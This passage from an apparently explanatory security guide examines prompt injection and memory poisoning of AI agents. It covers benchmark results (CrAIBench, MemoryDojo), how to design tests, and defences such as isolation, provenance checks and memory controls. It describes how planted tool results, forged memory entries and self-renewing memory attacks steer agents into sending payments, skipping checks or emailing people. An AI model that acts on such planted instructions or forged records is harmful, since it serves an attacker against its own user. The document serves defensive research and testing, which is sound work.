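| GPT-4o mini | 45.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 33.8% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.4% | 55.1% |

Memory injection succeeded more often than prompt injection on all four models, and in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, domain and system prompt. The exception was Claude Sonnet 3.5 on chain tasks with the default prompt, where prompt injection succeeded in 90% of cases and memory injection in 78%.

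Memory injection succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 75.4% of cases with the default prompt, 50.5% with the secure prompt and 39.5% with the confirmation prompt. The paper's headline figure of 55.1% is the average of these three rates. These results are from 2025, and the developers have since replaced all four models tested.

The paper's figures for utility under attack seem to include tasks that the agent completed while also doing what the attacker wanted. The paper's definition excludes such cases, counting only those where the agent carries out the user's request without doing anything for the attacker. But for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on trading tasks with the default prompt, the paper lists preserved utility in 165 of the 390 cases and an attack success rate equivalent to 288 cases, so at least 63 must have counted as both.

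### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the history

Patlan and colleagues used the same core text for both attacks, which removes one possible source of error. But at least four other things differed:

| | Prompt injection | Memory injection |
|---|---|---|
| Message role | Tool | User |
| Position | Inside a later tool result | Directly after the user's request |
| Introduction | A conspicuous "important message" that used the user's and the model's names | A neutral line about retrieved plans |
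| Exposure | Only if the agent called the right tool | Always |

The researchers chose the conspicuous wrapper because it had been the most successful in AgentDojo's tests. They meant to give prompt injection an advantage, but the wrapper may have had the opposite effect on newer models. AgentDojo published it in 2024, and a model trained later could have learned to distrust such messages. This might explain why prompt injection almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the experiment can't confirm it because it didn't include the same injection without the wrapper.

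Patlan and colleagues' explanation is that the model relies on a false record because it looks like part of the agent's own past. This is plausible, but the results would fit equally well if the model gave more weight to user messages than to tool results.

The comparison between domains has a similar problem. With the confirmation prompt, memory injection succeeded in 60–89% of DAO/NFT cases, depending on the model, but only 18–52% of chain cases. The researchers attribute this to the more manipulative wording of the DAO/NFT injections. But the tasks and tools also differed, so a fair test of wording would use both styles on the same tasks.

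CrAIBench shows that an agent can follow a malicious entry that its harness presents as memory, even after a warning. This result is useful to developers whose harnesses present memory the same way. The benchmark doesn't show that moving the same text from d to h would by itself make it more dangerous.

### Evidence that role, position and wording matter

Other experiments have varied these features more selectively, and each can change the results considerably.

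In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave models harmless instructions that contradicted each other, such as different spellings for the same field name. They kept the text fixed and changed only its position, message role or label. They collected about 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, testing some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

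When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the model followed the first one in 72–95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, it followed the first in only 23–63%. Moving an instruction from the end of one message to the start of another could therefore change an experiment's result, even if both messages have the same role.

The role had a less predictable effect. In one comparison, Laddha and colleagues put a policy either in the system message or in a user message labelled as the operator's policy, always before the conflicting instruction. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 combinations. However, these models' formats also put the tool definitions in the system message, so the policy's position relative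 to the definitions changed too.

The effect also varied between model families. When an early operator policy conflicted with a later instruction, the two gpt-oss models followed the policy 63% and 76% of the time, while the Qwen 3 models followed it only 6–17% of the time. The study didn't include closed models such as Claude, so the maintainer can't use it to predict how her agent will behave, but she can copy its method.

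*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) hid the same command in web pages, using 212 templates that varied its formatting and claimed author. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack was more likely to succeed when the model's internal representation of the text resembled that of a user's message. Some templates produced this resemblance just by stating that the text came from the user. A test that changes only the official message role may therefore miss the influence of a false label in the text.

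Position can also matter within a task. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 60% of the time at the first position in a chain of tool calls and never at the fourth or fifth. But the agent had at most five turns, so it may have had little chance to act on text it read that late.

Whether the agent saves a text to memory at all can depend on the wording. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) combined five wordings with four layouts. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 saved the planted item in 94–98% of cases when the text was an urgent command or an explicit request to save it, but in only 3–8% when the text was a brief note or an indirect hint. Claude Haiku 4.5 never saved the item when the text was a brief note or an indirect hint, and its highest rate for any wording was 24%. The layout made little difference.

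### A cleaner test

The model doesn't receive the labels d and h, so if a passage has more influence as history than as data, the reason must be something in the model's input, such as the passage's message role, its position or the line that introduces it. The maintainer can test each of these separately.

Her target should be harmless, for example getting the agent to end its review with a particular word that it would otherwise never use. She then prepares two versions of each factor:

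| Factor | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Part, as stated in the introduction | A comment just fetched | A note saved in an earlier session |
| Message role | Tool | User |
| Position | Directly after her request | Immediately before the model replies |
| Wording | A request to use the word | A record that earlier reviews used it |

Four factors with two versions each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and testing them all is called a factorial design. To measure the effect of the role, she compares the eight combinations that use the tool role with the eight that use the user role. Each version of the other factors appears equally often in both groups, so those factors can't explain a difference between them.

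All four pairings of part and role occur in real agents. A fetched comment normally has the tool role, but it has the user role if someone pastes it into a request. A saved note has the user role in CrAIBench and the tool role in OpenClaw, where a search tool returns it.

She can start from the recorded request for step 3 and change only the planted passage. A passage in the tool role needs a matching tool call in the record, so she should leave the same calls in every version of the request. She should also keep the model, harness version and settings fixed, run the requests in random order, and start each run with a fresh copy of the project and its memory.

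Each scenario also needs a run without planted text to show whether the agent can do the task and whether it uses the target word by chance. Another run with a harmless passage of the same length would show whether the extra text alone makes the agent's reviews worse.

A replayed request helps explain why a passage has influence, but it measures only what the model does after the passage has reached it. To see how often the passage reaches the model, the maintainer should then do complete runs in her real harness, planting the text in a test pull request and letting the agent fetch, summarize and save it.

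### How many trials it takes

The number of runs depends on the smallest difference the maintainer wants to detect. For two success rates p_1 and p_2, a standard estimate is

n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_1 − p_2)²

n is the number of runs for each version. Setting z_α = 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and z_β = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Together they make the first factor about 7.85.

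| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 79 |
| 20% and 30% | 291 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 2% and 5% | 586 |

If she wants to tell 20% from 30%, she needs 291 runs for each version of a factor, or 582 in total. Dividing these among the 16 combinations and rounding up gives 37 runs per combination, which raises the total to 592. The same 592 runs can test all four factors because every run uses one version of each.

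Testing four factors gives four chances of a false alarm. If she lowers the limit for each from 5% to 1.25% to compensate, she needs 832 runs. She would need even more to test whether two factors reinforce each other, for example whether a false record works especially well in the user role. Detecting a 10-point difference between two effects takes about four times as many runs as detecting a 10-point effect (about 2,370 instead of 592).

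The formula assumes independent runs. Running the same pull request 37 times would mostly show how the agent handles that one. Writing 37 different scenarios and running each once in all 16 combinations would be better. Laddha and colleagues ran most of their trials three times but calculated their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios, so the repeats didn't make the results look more certain than they were.

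CrAIBench had plenty of cases to detect the difference it found between the two attacks. Ten times as many would have made the 55.1% figure more precise, but the attacks would still have differed in role, position and how they were introduced.

### Following a planted item through memory

CrAIBench puts the malicious entry directly into the context, so it skips the stages where an agent saves and retrieves a memory. MPBench, described earlier, covers both stages but tests only one later session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) followed planted text through as many as 59 later sessions.

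MemoryDojo has 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks that one agent carries out in order. The tasks come from AgentDojo's four domains. In 93 trajectories all the tasks are from one domain, and in 31 the domains are mixed. The other 31 use the same mixed tasks but first fill the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations.

Each session starts with an empty context, to which the harness adds any memories that match the new request. After the task, the memory system processes a record of the session and saves what it considers useful. In the main tests, the researchers added the attacker's text once, to a single tool result in the first session, and then let the agent carry on with its ordinary tasks. They recorded what happened at three stages:

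1. **Storage:** After the first session, a language model compared the saved memories with the planted text. It counted exact copies, rewritten versions and fragments.
2. **Retrieval:** At each later session, the model checked whether the retrieved memories contained any of the planted text.
3. **Action:** The researchers checked whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending a certain payment.

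They compared five memory systems. A-MEM stores linked notes, Graphiti stores a network of facts, and Mem0 stores facts extracted from each session. Memora links facts to the sessions they came from. Letta keeps some memories permanently in the context and searches for others.

The table gives the single-domain results with GPT-5.6 Luna. The first figure in each cell is for the researchers' original text, and the second is for a version that another model repeatedly revised for that memory system.

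| Memory system | Stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Trajectories with at least one such action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% / 97.8% | 89.8% / 93.4% | 21.0% / 44.0% | 45.7% / 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% / 100% | 33.4% / 30.6% | 7.8% / 9.3% | 24.7% / 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% / 95.7% | 64.9% / 72.2% | 15.3% / 46.3% | 16.7% / 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% / 77.4% | 56.7% / 71.7% | 7.9% / 21.0% | 14.5% / 39.8% |
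| Memora | 97.8% / 98.9% | 86.2% / 92.8% | 20.4% / 29.8% | 38.7% / 66.7% |

One of the last two columns gives the risk to a single later task, and the other gives the risk that something goes wrong at least once in a series of tasks. The second risk is higher because each task is another chance for something to go wrong.

Measuring storage, retrieval and action separately shows where an attack fails. Graphiti saved the planted text almost every time but retrieved it for only about a third of later tasks. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the exact text, but its search returned short facts that omitted it. With Letta, rewording the planted text barely improved retrieval, but the chance that the agent acted on the retrieved text rose from 23.6% to 64.1%.

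A-MEM also made copies of the planted text. In the test with the revised text, 63% of its retrievals of that text included an entry it had written or changed after the first session. Deleting the original entry wouldn't have removed these copies.

Older memories provided some protection. When the researchers filled the memory with ordinary conversations before the mixed tasks, Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the agent never acted on the text in a later task. With Memora, however, the agent still acted on it at least once in 45.2% of runs. A test that starts with an empty memory may exaggerate the risk for an agent that has been in use for months, but the size of this effect depends on the memory system.

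The study doesn't isolate the effect of how each system stores its memories. For example, A-MEM returned at most 5 notes while Mem0 returned up to 20 results, so the systems also differed in how much text reached the model. Yang and colleagues describe their results as a comparison of complete setups, and developers choosing between these systems should read them that way.

### What a low score can hide

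A low score may only mean that the test used a weak attack. In MemoryDojo, revising the attack text raised the share of affected later tasks by 1.6 to 31 percentage points. The increase was largest for Letta, which had looked fairly safe when measured by the share of affected trajectories. A fixed set of attacks is still useful for checking whether a change to the harness has made the agent more vulnerable.

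The test may also have ended too early. With Mem0, the revised text was less successful than the original in the first session (9.7% compared with 21.0%), but afterwards it affected 39.8% of trajectories, compared with 14.5% for the original. Testing only the first session would have made the revised text look safer than the original.

As with poisoned document collections, the maintainer should report how often the planted text was in the context and how often the agent then followed it. On GPT-5.4 mini, Graphiti retrieved the planted text for 38.1% of later tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 0.3%, so missed retrievals explain only part of the low score.

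An agent that can't do its job may look secure. In CrAIBench, the confirmation prompt cut the success rate of prompt injection against GPT-4o from 73.8% to 5.3%. It also cut the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack from 90% to 19%, probably because the agent kept asking for an approval that nobody in the simulation could give. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still completed 75% of its tasks with the same prompt, so its low attack success rate is better evidence of security. Reporting attack success separately for the tasks an agent can complete without an attack would show whether it resists attacks or just can't do the tasks.

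Reading the agent's replies isn't a reliable way to find successful attacks. In Laddha and colleagues' experiments, a keyword search flagged at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions as mentioning a conflict or expressing doubt. The maintainer should instead check for the target word and examine the recorded tool calls.

Finally, a score of zero may come from too few runs. If none of 30 independent runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1%, she would need 299 runs without a success.

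## Protecting each part

Once the maintainer knows which passages can steer her agent, she can decide which to keep out of the context. Some outside text has to stay because the agent's job is to read it, so she also needs to restrict what the agent can do after reading it.

### Four properties of a secure action

Siu and colleagues' four security properties help in working out what a defence checks and what it ignores. Each one could fail separately in the pull request review:

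| Property | Requirement | A violation in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The run as a whole pursues what the user authorized | The agent starts redesigning the project |
| Action alignment | Each action serves that task | The agent opens the maintainer's email during the review |
| Source authorization | Only authenticated sources give the agent instructions | The agent skips a folder because the contributor's text tells it to |
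| Data isolation | Information goes only where permissions allow | The agent copies a password from her settings into a public comment |

Siu and colleagues combine the properties into one test for an action a_t in a context C_t. Slightly shortened, it is

secure(a_t, C_t) ⇔ o_0 ∈ O ∧ H_Tr = 1 ∧ H_a = 1 ∧ (s ∈ S_auth,t ∨ H_a = 1) ∧ (s, s′) ∈ R

Here o_0 is the objective of the user's request, and O is the set of objectives the agent may pursue. H_Tr is 1 if the run so far serves the objective, and H_a is 1 if the action does. R is the set of permitted information flows from a source s to a destination s′. The last two conditions must hold for every source and destination involved.

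The condition in brackets represents source authorization. It lets an outside source prompt an action that serves the task, such as when a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website. But the formula already requires H_a = 1, so this condition can never fail on its own. Siu and colleagues give an example of a violation in which a recipe page tells a cooking assistant which of the user's payment methods to use. Their formula would accept this because paying for ingredients serves the task. A stricter rule would require an authenticated source for sensitive choices, such as whom to pay or whether to merge, even when the action fits the task.

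Checking source authorization also requires two attribution functions. Instruction attribution (I) identifies the inputs that the agent followed as instructions when it chose an action. Source attribution (L) identifies where each input came from. Siu and colleagues present both as ideals, and no system fully implements them. Researchers can estimate I from a model's attention patterns, for example, but only coarsely, and L would require tracking information through the neural network. Real defences have to approximate these functions or work without them.

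### Fewer sources and fewer tools

The simplest defence is to load less text. Li and colleagues are discussing with vendors how harnesses could use fewer context sources. The maintainer can remove some herself by uninstalling skills she doesn't need, turning off saved memory during reviews of strangers' code, and starting the agent on the main branch. These measures mainly protect stored knowledge (k) and history (h), but the agent loses useful information, such as a note that one of the tests often fails for no reason.

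Starting the agent on the main branch doesn't always keep out a contributor's instruction files. Some harnesses load a folder's instruction file when the agent accesses that folder, so they could still load one from a copy of the contributor's branch elsewhere on the computer. The maintainer can avoid this by giving the agent the changed lines as text and having separate software run the tests.

She can also limit where anything the agent saves takes effect by running reviews in a container, an isolated environment with its own home folder. Her usual memories and skills wouldn't load there, and deleting the container would remove whatever the agent had saved in it. The container shouldn't have access to her real home folder, or the agent could still change her files there.

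The maintainer has to know that a source exists before she can remove it. Li and colleagues propose that vendors publish a context manifest, a list of every source a harness can load, with its role, scope and loading rules. They compare it to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. For example, an entry might list the five latest commit messages, which the harness loads at launch in the system role. The maintainer would still need her inventory, which describes what the harness loaded in one session, to find out who wrote those five messages.

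Giving an agent fewer tools limits the damage from injected text that reaches it. A tool filter selects the tools a task needs before the agent reads any outside data. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on isolating tool results, reports that a tool filter lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 30.7% to 8.3% with GPT-4o mini. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell only from 63.5% to 61.5%. A tool filter supports action alignment, but an attacker can still misuse a tool that the task requires. The maintainer's agent only needs to read the pull request and write a review, so she can give it an account without permission to merge.

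Such limits are harder to accept when the risky action is the agent's purpose. Patlan and colleagues point out that a wallet agent would be safer if it couldn't send funds, but it would be of little use to someone who wants it to trade.

### Delimiters and message roles

Another defence that adds only a few tokens is to put delimiters around outside text and tell the model to treat it as data. This protects incoming data (d), but inconsistently. In Wen and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded 35.2% of the time with a defence of this type called spotlighting and 30.7% without it. Repeating the user's request after the outside text worked better, lowering the rate to 14.7%. Siu and colleagues report that neither method cut successful attacks by more than 28% in AgentDojo's original results.

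Role training, in which developers train a model to give higher message roles priority, requires no work from the maintainer. In principle it protects every part of the context, because the model should follow the user's instruction over a conflicting one in a tool result. The evidence on how well models keep this ranking is mixed. Laddha and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight models differ widely in how often they follow an early operator policy over a later conflicting instruction, and that moving the policy to the system message can make them less likely to follow it.

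That study didn't include closed models. Anthropic's July comparison did, but it measured successful injections rather than the ranking itself. Attacks succeeded about 22 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant one, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of delimiter.

Role training also depends on the harness labeling text correctly. If a harness puts a contributor's commit message in the system role, a model that ranks roles perfectly will give the message more authority than the maintainer's request. About 65% of the sources that Li and colleagues verified enter the context in the system role, including some that a contributor can write to. In their tests, GPT-5.5 followed 1,034 of the 1,315 harmless instructions (79%) that reached a source with a higher role or wider scope.

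Delimiters and role training are meant to improve source authorization, but neither identifies which input caused an action. Both also target instructions, so they can miss forged data, which contains no instructions. Wen and colleagues note that published defences often fail once attackers adapt their text to them.

### Fine-tuning against false memories

Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Patlan and colleagues tried this with Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024. They took 2,199 requests for blockchain tool calls, created versions of them with memory injections, and added 3,000 ordinary tool-calling tasks. For each task, GPT-4o generated a short example of the reasoning the model should learn.

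The researchers then tested the model on 31 tasks and 121 memory injections. Fine-tuning lowered the number of successful attacks from 103 (85.1%) to 2 (1.7%). Utility under attack rose from 44.6% to 85.1%, and benign utility rose slightly, to 87.1%. Prompt-based defences stopped only about 30% of the attacks and also reduced utility under attack.

Two of the 121 attacks succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5–5.8% for the true success rate. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because this interval assumes the attacks were independent, but they shared only 31 tasks.

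The large drop was also measured under narrow conditions. Every test task needed only a single step, whereas a real agent might read a false record again at each of many steps. The training and the test both used memory injections in blockchain tasks, so the model may have learned to recognize that kind of attack but not false records in general. Siu and colleagues warn that defensive fine-tuning mainly teaches known patterns and can reduce a model's other abilities.

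Someone using a vendor's coding agent usually can't retrain its model. For a developer who can, fine-tuning is worth trying for history (h), where prompts have worked poorly. The developer would need to repeat the training and tests with each new model.

### Keeping raw tool results out of the main context

Isolation reduces what a successful injection can reach. Wen and colleagues' system, AgentSys, has a main agent that decides what to do, and workers that read the tool results. Each worker is a separate run of the model with its own short context:

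1. The main agent requests a tool call and lists the fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address. It has to do this before the tool returns anything.
2. The harness runs the tool and gives the raw result to a worker. The worker also receives the list of fields and a log of earlier calls, but not the user's request or the main conversation.
3. The worker extracts the fields and returns them as JSON.
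4. The harness adds this JSON to the main context and discards the worker's context.

A worker may need to call more tools. If a call could change something, for example by sending an email, a validator model first compares it with the user's request and the log of calls. The validator never reads the raw tool result, so text planted there can't influence it directly. If the validator rejects the call, a sanitizer model removes apparent instructions from the result and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

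In the formula, the raw result belongs to d in the worker's context. Only the short answer enters d in the main context and later moves into h. A malicious sentence in the raw text therefore can't influence every later step of the task. In AgentDojo tasks with four tool calls and no defence, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the planted text appeared in the first result and 15.4% when it appeared in the second. Differences between the tasks may account for part of that gap.

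Wen and colleagues measured the contribution of each component by removing it. These results are for GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo:

| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Validator and sanitizer, no isolation | 62.5% | 8.6% |
| Isolation only | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| Isolation, with every result sanitized | 50.9% | 0.2% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |

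Isolation provides most of the security, while the validator and sanitizer mainly help the agent finish more tasks. The full system used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent (3.25 million compared with 0.82 million).

The researchers also tested attackers who knew how AgentSys works. A handwritten attack that asked the worker to add an extra field succeeded 1.4% of the time. The success rate was 2.1% overall and 6.9% in banking tasks for attacks that another model repeatedly revised. The paper calls the returned values "schema-validated", but the main agent checks only that they form a valid JSON object. Rejecting unexpected fields and wrong types would fix this, but a text field could still contain an instruction, and the validator doesn't check the main agent's own calls.

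Models newer than GPT-4o mini resist known injections much better even without an isolation system, so isolation may now be more useful against new attacks. But it doesn't reliably stop forged data, as Choi and colleagues' tests of a separate reading model showed. For example, a worker that mistakes a stranger's comment for a maintainer's will return the wrong name in a valid field.

In the pull request review, raw tool results make up 19,000 of the 40,000 tokens at step 3. Suppose workers replaced them with 1,000 tokens of answers, and the maintainer started the agent on the main branch. The main context would shrink to 22,000 tokens, of which the contributor could have written or influenced about 1,000, or 4.5%, instead of 53.75%. (As in the original count, this leaves out the agent's own messages.)

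But an isolated worker would still have to read the code, and a malicious comment could cause it to return an empty list of problems. Isolation would protect the main agent's tools and memory, but it wouldn't make the verdict reliable. It also suits tasks where the agent already knows which fields it needs, whereas a code reviewer often doesn't know what to look for until she has read the change.

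### Checking where values came from

Another approach lets the agent read outside text but keeps that text from determining sensitive actions. In CaMeL, a 2025 system, one model plans from the user's request alone. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted data. The system tracks where each value came from and checks it before a tool can use it. This supports source authorization and data isolation.

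CaMeL is very secure but completes few tasks. When Wen and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o mini, no attacks succeeded, but it completed only 30.0% of tasks when not under attack and used more than seven times as many tokens as the undefended agent. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, with a utility of 31.0%. Both sets of figures come from researchers presenting an alternative to CaMeL, but they agree closely. A fixed plan is a particular problem for code review, where one changed line may show the agent that it needs to open another file.

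FIDES, the labelling system mentioned earlier, checks its trust and confidentiality labels before an agent acts. A harness using it could refuse to merge when untrusted text had contributed to the decision, but it would also restrict some legitimate actions.

Sequeira and colleagues' system, Agent-Sentry, learns what an agent normally does from earlier runs. For each tool call, the agent reports where every argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry then checks the call in up to three stages:

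1. A classifier compares the sequence of calls and the origins of the arguments with earlier runs, and allows, blocks or passes on the call.
2. If the classifier is unsure, a second check allows the call if its sensitive values are on an approved list and come from trusted sources.
3. A language model compares any remaining call with the user's request.

In one example, the user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, but planted text contains an instruction to email a colleague. The colleague's address is on the approved list because other tasks require it, so checking only the address would let the email through. Agent-Sentry detects that the address came from an untrusted tool result in this run. The language model then blocks the call because the user didn't ask to email anyone.

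How well the system works depends heavily on the data it has learned from:

| Test | Version | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' benchmark, unseen runs | Trained classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, unseen runs | Trained classifier | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, unseen runs | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the same runs used to set up the system | Rules | 95.1% | 94.3% |

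The paper's abstract gives the figures in the last row. The rows for unseen runs are a better guide to new tasks, although AgentDojo and AgentDyn provided only 126 legitimate runs in total. On the paper's own benchmark, which has at least 5,000 legitimate runs per agent, the classifier allowed 91.8% of legitimate runs by a GitHub agent and blocked 95.8% of attacks. On unseen GitHub tasks from AgentDyn, it allowed only 53.8% of legitimate runs. GitHub agents often need values from issues and other outside text, so their normal work resembles an attack.

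Agent-Sentry is fast because it rarely calls the language model. On Sequeira and colleagues' own benchmark, only 3.1% of decisions reached the model, and the checks added an average of 0.07 seconds per run. However, the agent itself reports where each value came from, and the researchers don't fully trust these reports alone, since a misled agent could also be wrong about its sources.

The system checks only tool calls that have an effect outside the agent, so it doesn't cover attacks that change only the agent's answer. It might stop the maintainer's agent from merging a malicious change, but it wouldn't stop the agent from writing that the change is safe.

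For the few actions that matter most, simpler checks can help. Patlan and colleagues suggest a fixed list of approved payment addresses, or confirmation through a separate channel such as a phone notification. The list hinders users who often pay new people, and frequent confirmations take away the benefit of an automatic agent. Merges are rare enough for confirmation to be practical. The harness should write the confirmation message from its own record of the changed files, because a misled model may describe them wrongly.

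### Controls on memory

Lin and colleagues, several of whom work for the memory-technology company MemTensor, propose that an agent's memory system should meet five requirements. Every entry should have an authorized source and a traceable origin. Users should be able to retrieve only the entries they have permission to read. Administrators should be able to restore an earlier state and test whether deleted information is gone.

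For the source of an entry, the rule is

∀m ∈ M_t: src(m) ≠ ⊥ ∧ auth_W(src(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1

M_t is the memory at time t, src(m) is the source of entry m, and ⊥ means the source is missing. The function auth_W is 1 if the source had permission to write the entry at t_w(m), the time it was written. The maintainer could apply the rule by blocking all new memories during reviews of outsiders' code. She could also approve each entry herself, as in VerificAgent, where people check proposed memories before the agent can use them. Approval takes time, and she might accept a false statement that looks ordinary. The sandbox should also prevent the contributor's code from writing to the memory folder.

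Software can check memory entries as the agent saves them. Karamchandani and colleagues built SENTINEL to catch the forged records of completed checks used in their own attack. Simple filters look for suspicious words, sources and patterns, and then a Reasoning Guard looks for five signs of forgery. The guard also checks ordinary memories that resemble records of the agent's reasoning. SENTINEL reduced the attack success rate to as low as 0%, added less than 1 millisecond per saved entry, and flagged none of 326 genuine records. With only that many records tested, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as 0.9%.

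The source filter didn't help against these forgeries, because the attacker could label an entry as the agent's own verified work. The Reasoning Guard had to catch them from their structure and wording. Karamchandani and colleagues didn't test an attacker with full knowledge of the system, who might be able to write forgeries that avoid the five signs.

A memory can also be verified when the agent retrieves it. In Proof-of-Execution Memory, a system that Lin and colleagues describe, the agent can skip a completed check only if there is a receipt for it from the harness, the trusted software that runs the agent's tools. For example, a saved note that the tests passed would not be enough. The harness would need its own record of running those tests on that exact version of the code. The receipt proves that the tests ran, but not that they were good tests.

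Expiry dates limit how long a false entry can do harm. However, Lin and colleagues warn that keeping recent or frequently used memories may preserve malicious entries and discard useful ones. They also cite an attack whose planted text renews itself through later memory updates. The expiry period should therefore start when the original text arrives, and rewriting a note shouldn't reset it.

When several people share an agent, the memory system also has to keep their entries apart. For a query q from user π, the search R should return only entries whose permitted users, scope(m), include π:

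R(q, π, M_t) ⊆ {m ∈ M_t : π ∈ scope(m)}

Lin and colleagues cite tests with simulated users in which three kinds of data isolation each prevented one user's entries from reaching another: storing them separately, filtering the search by owner, and checking the owner of each result. Any of these would have blocked the route from Discord to X in the ElizaOS attack, as long as the entry still belonged to the attacker. But isolation also stops users from benefiting from each other's genuine experience, and it doesn't help if the agent saves a stranger's claim as the maintainer's own note.

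If a false entry gets through anyway, the maintainer can restore a copy of the memory from before the review. Restoring it also removes useful notes saved since then, and it can't undo a merge or a posted comment. It shouldn't bring back entries she has deliberately deleted. She should also start a new session, because a summary or plan in the current one may still contain the false claim.

An agent with no memories would easily meet most of these requirements, so Lin and colleagues also require a minimum score on tasks that need memory. This minimum is higher than the agent's score with its memory turned off.

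### Defences for the pull request review

The maintainer can combine several of these defences, starting with the ones that remove text or permissions she doesn't need:

| Part | Main writer | Suitable defence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (p) | The maintainer | Accept requests only from her account, and supply outside documents separately | Outside text that she pastes into a request |
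| Incoming data (d): the pull request | The contributor | Have an isolated worker read it, and give the agent no permission to merge | The worker misses a flaw or believes forged data |
| Incoming data (d): test output | The project's tests and the contributor's code | Run the tests in a sandbox and read the exit code | The code interferes with the test program |
| Stored knowledge (k): instruction files, settings and commit messages | The contributor, on the contributor's branch | Start on the main branch and keep the other branch out of the agent's folders | Malicious text that the project has already accepted |
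| Stored knowledge (k): system prompt, skills and tool descriptions | Vendors and publishers | Install few components, and compare the request log with a context manifest if the vendor provides one | A compromised vendor, or harmful code behind a harmless description |
| Interaction history (h): current session | The agent, after reading the contributor's text | Track where claims came from, and start a new session for each review | The agent repeats a false claim in its own words |
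| Interaction history (h): saved notes | The agent, and any program that can edit the files | Block saving during reviews, or approve each note and keep a backup | A false note that looks ordinary enough to approve |
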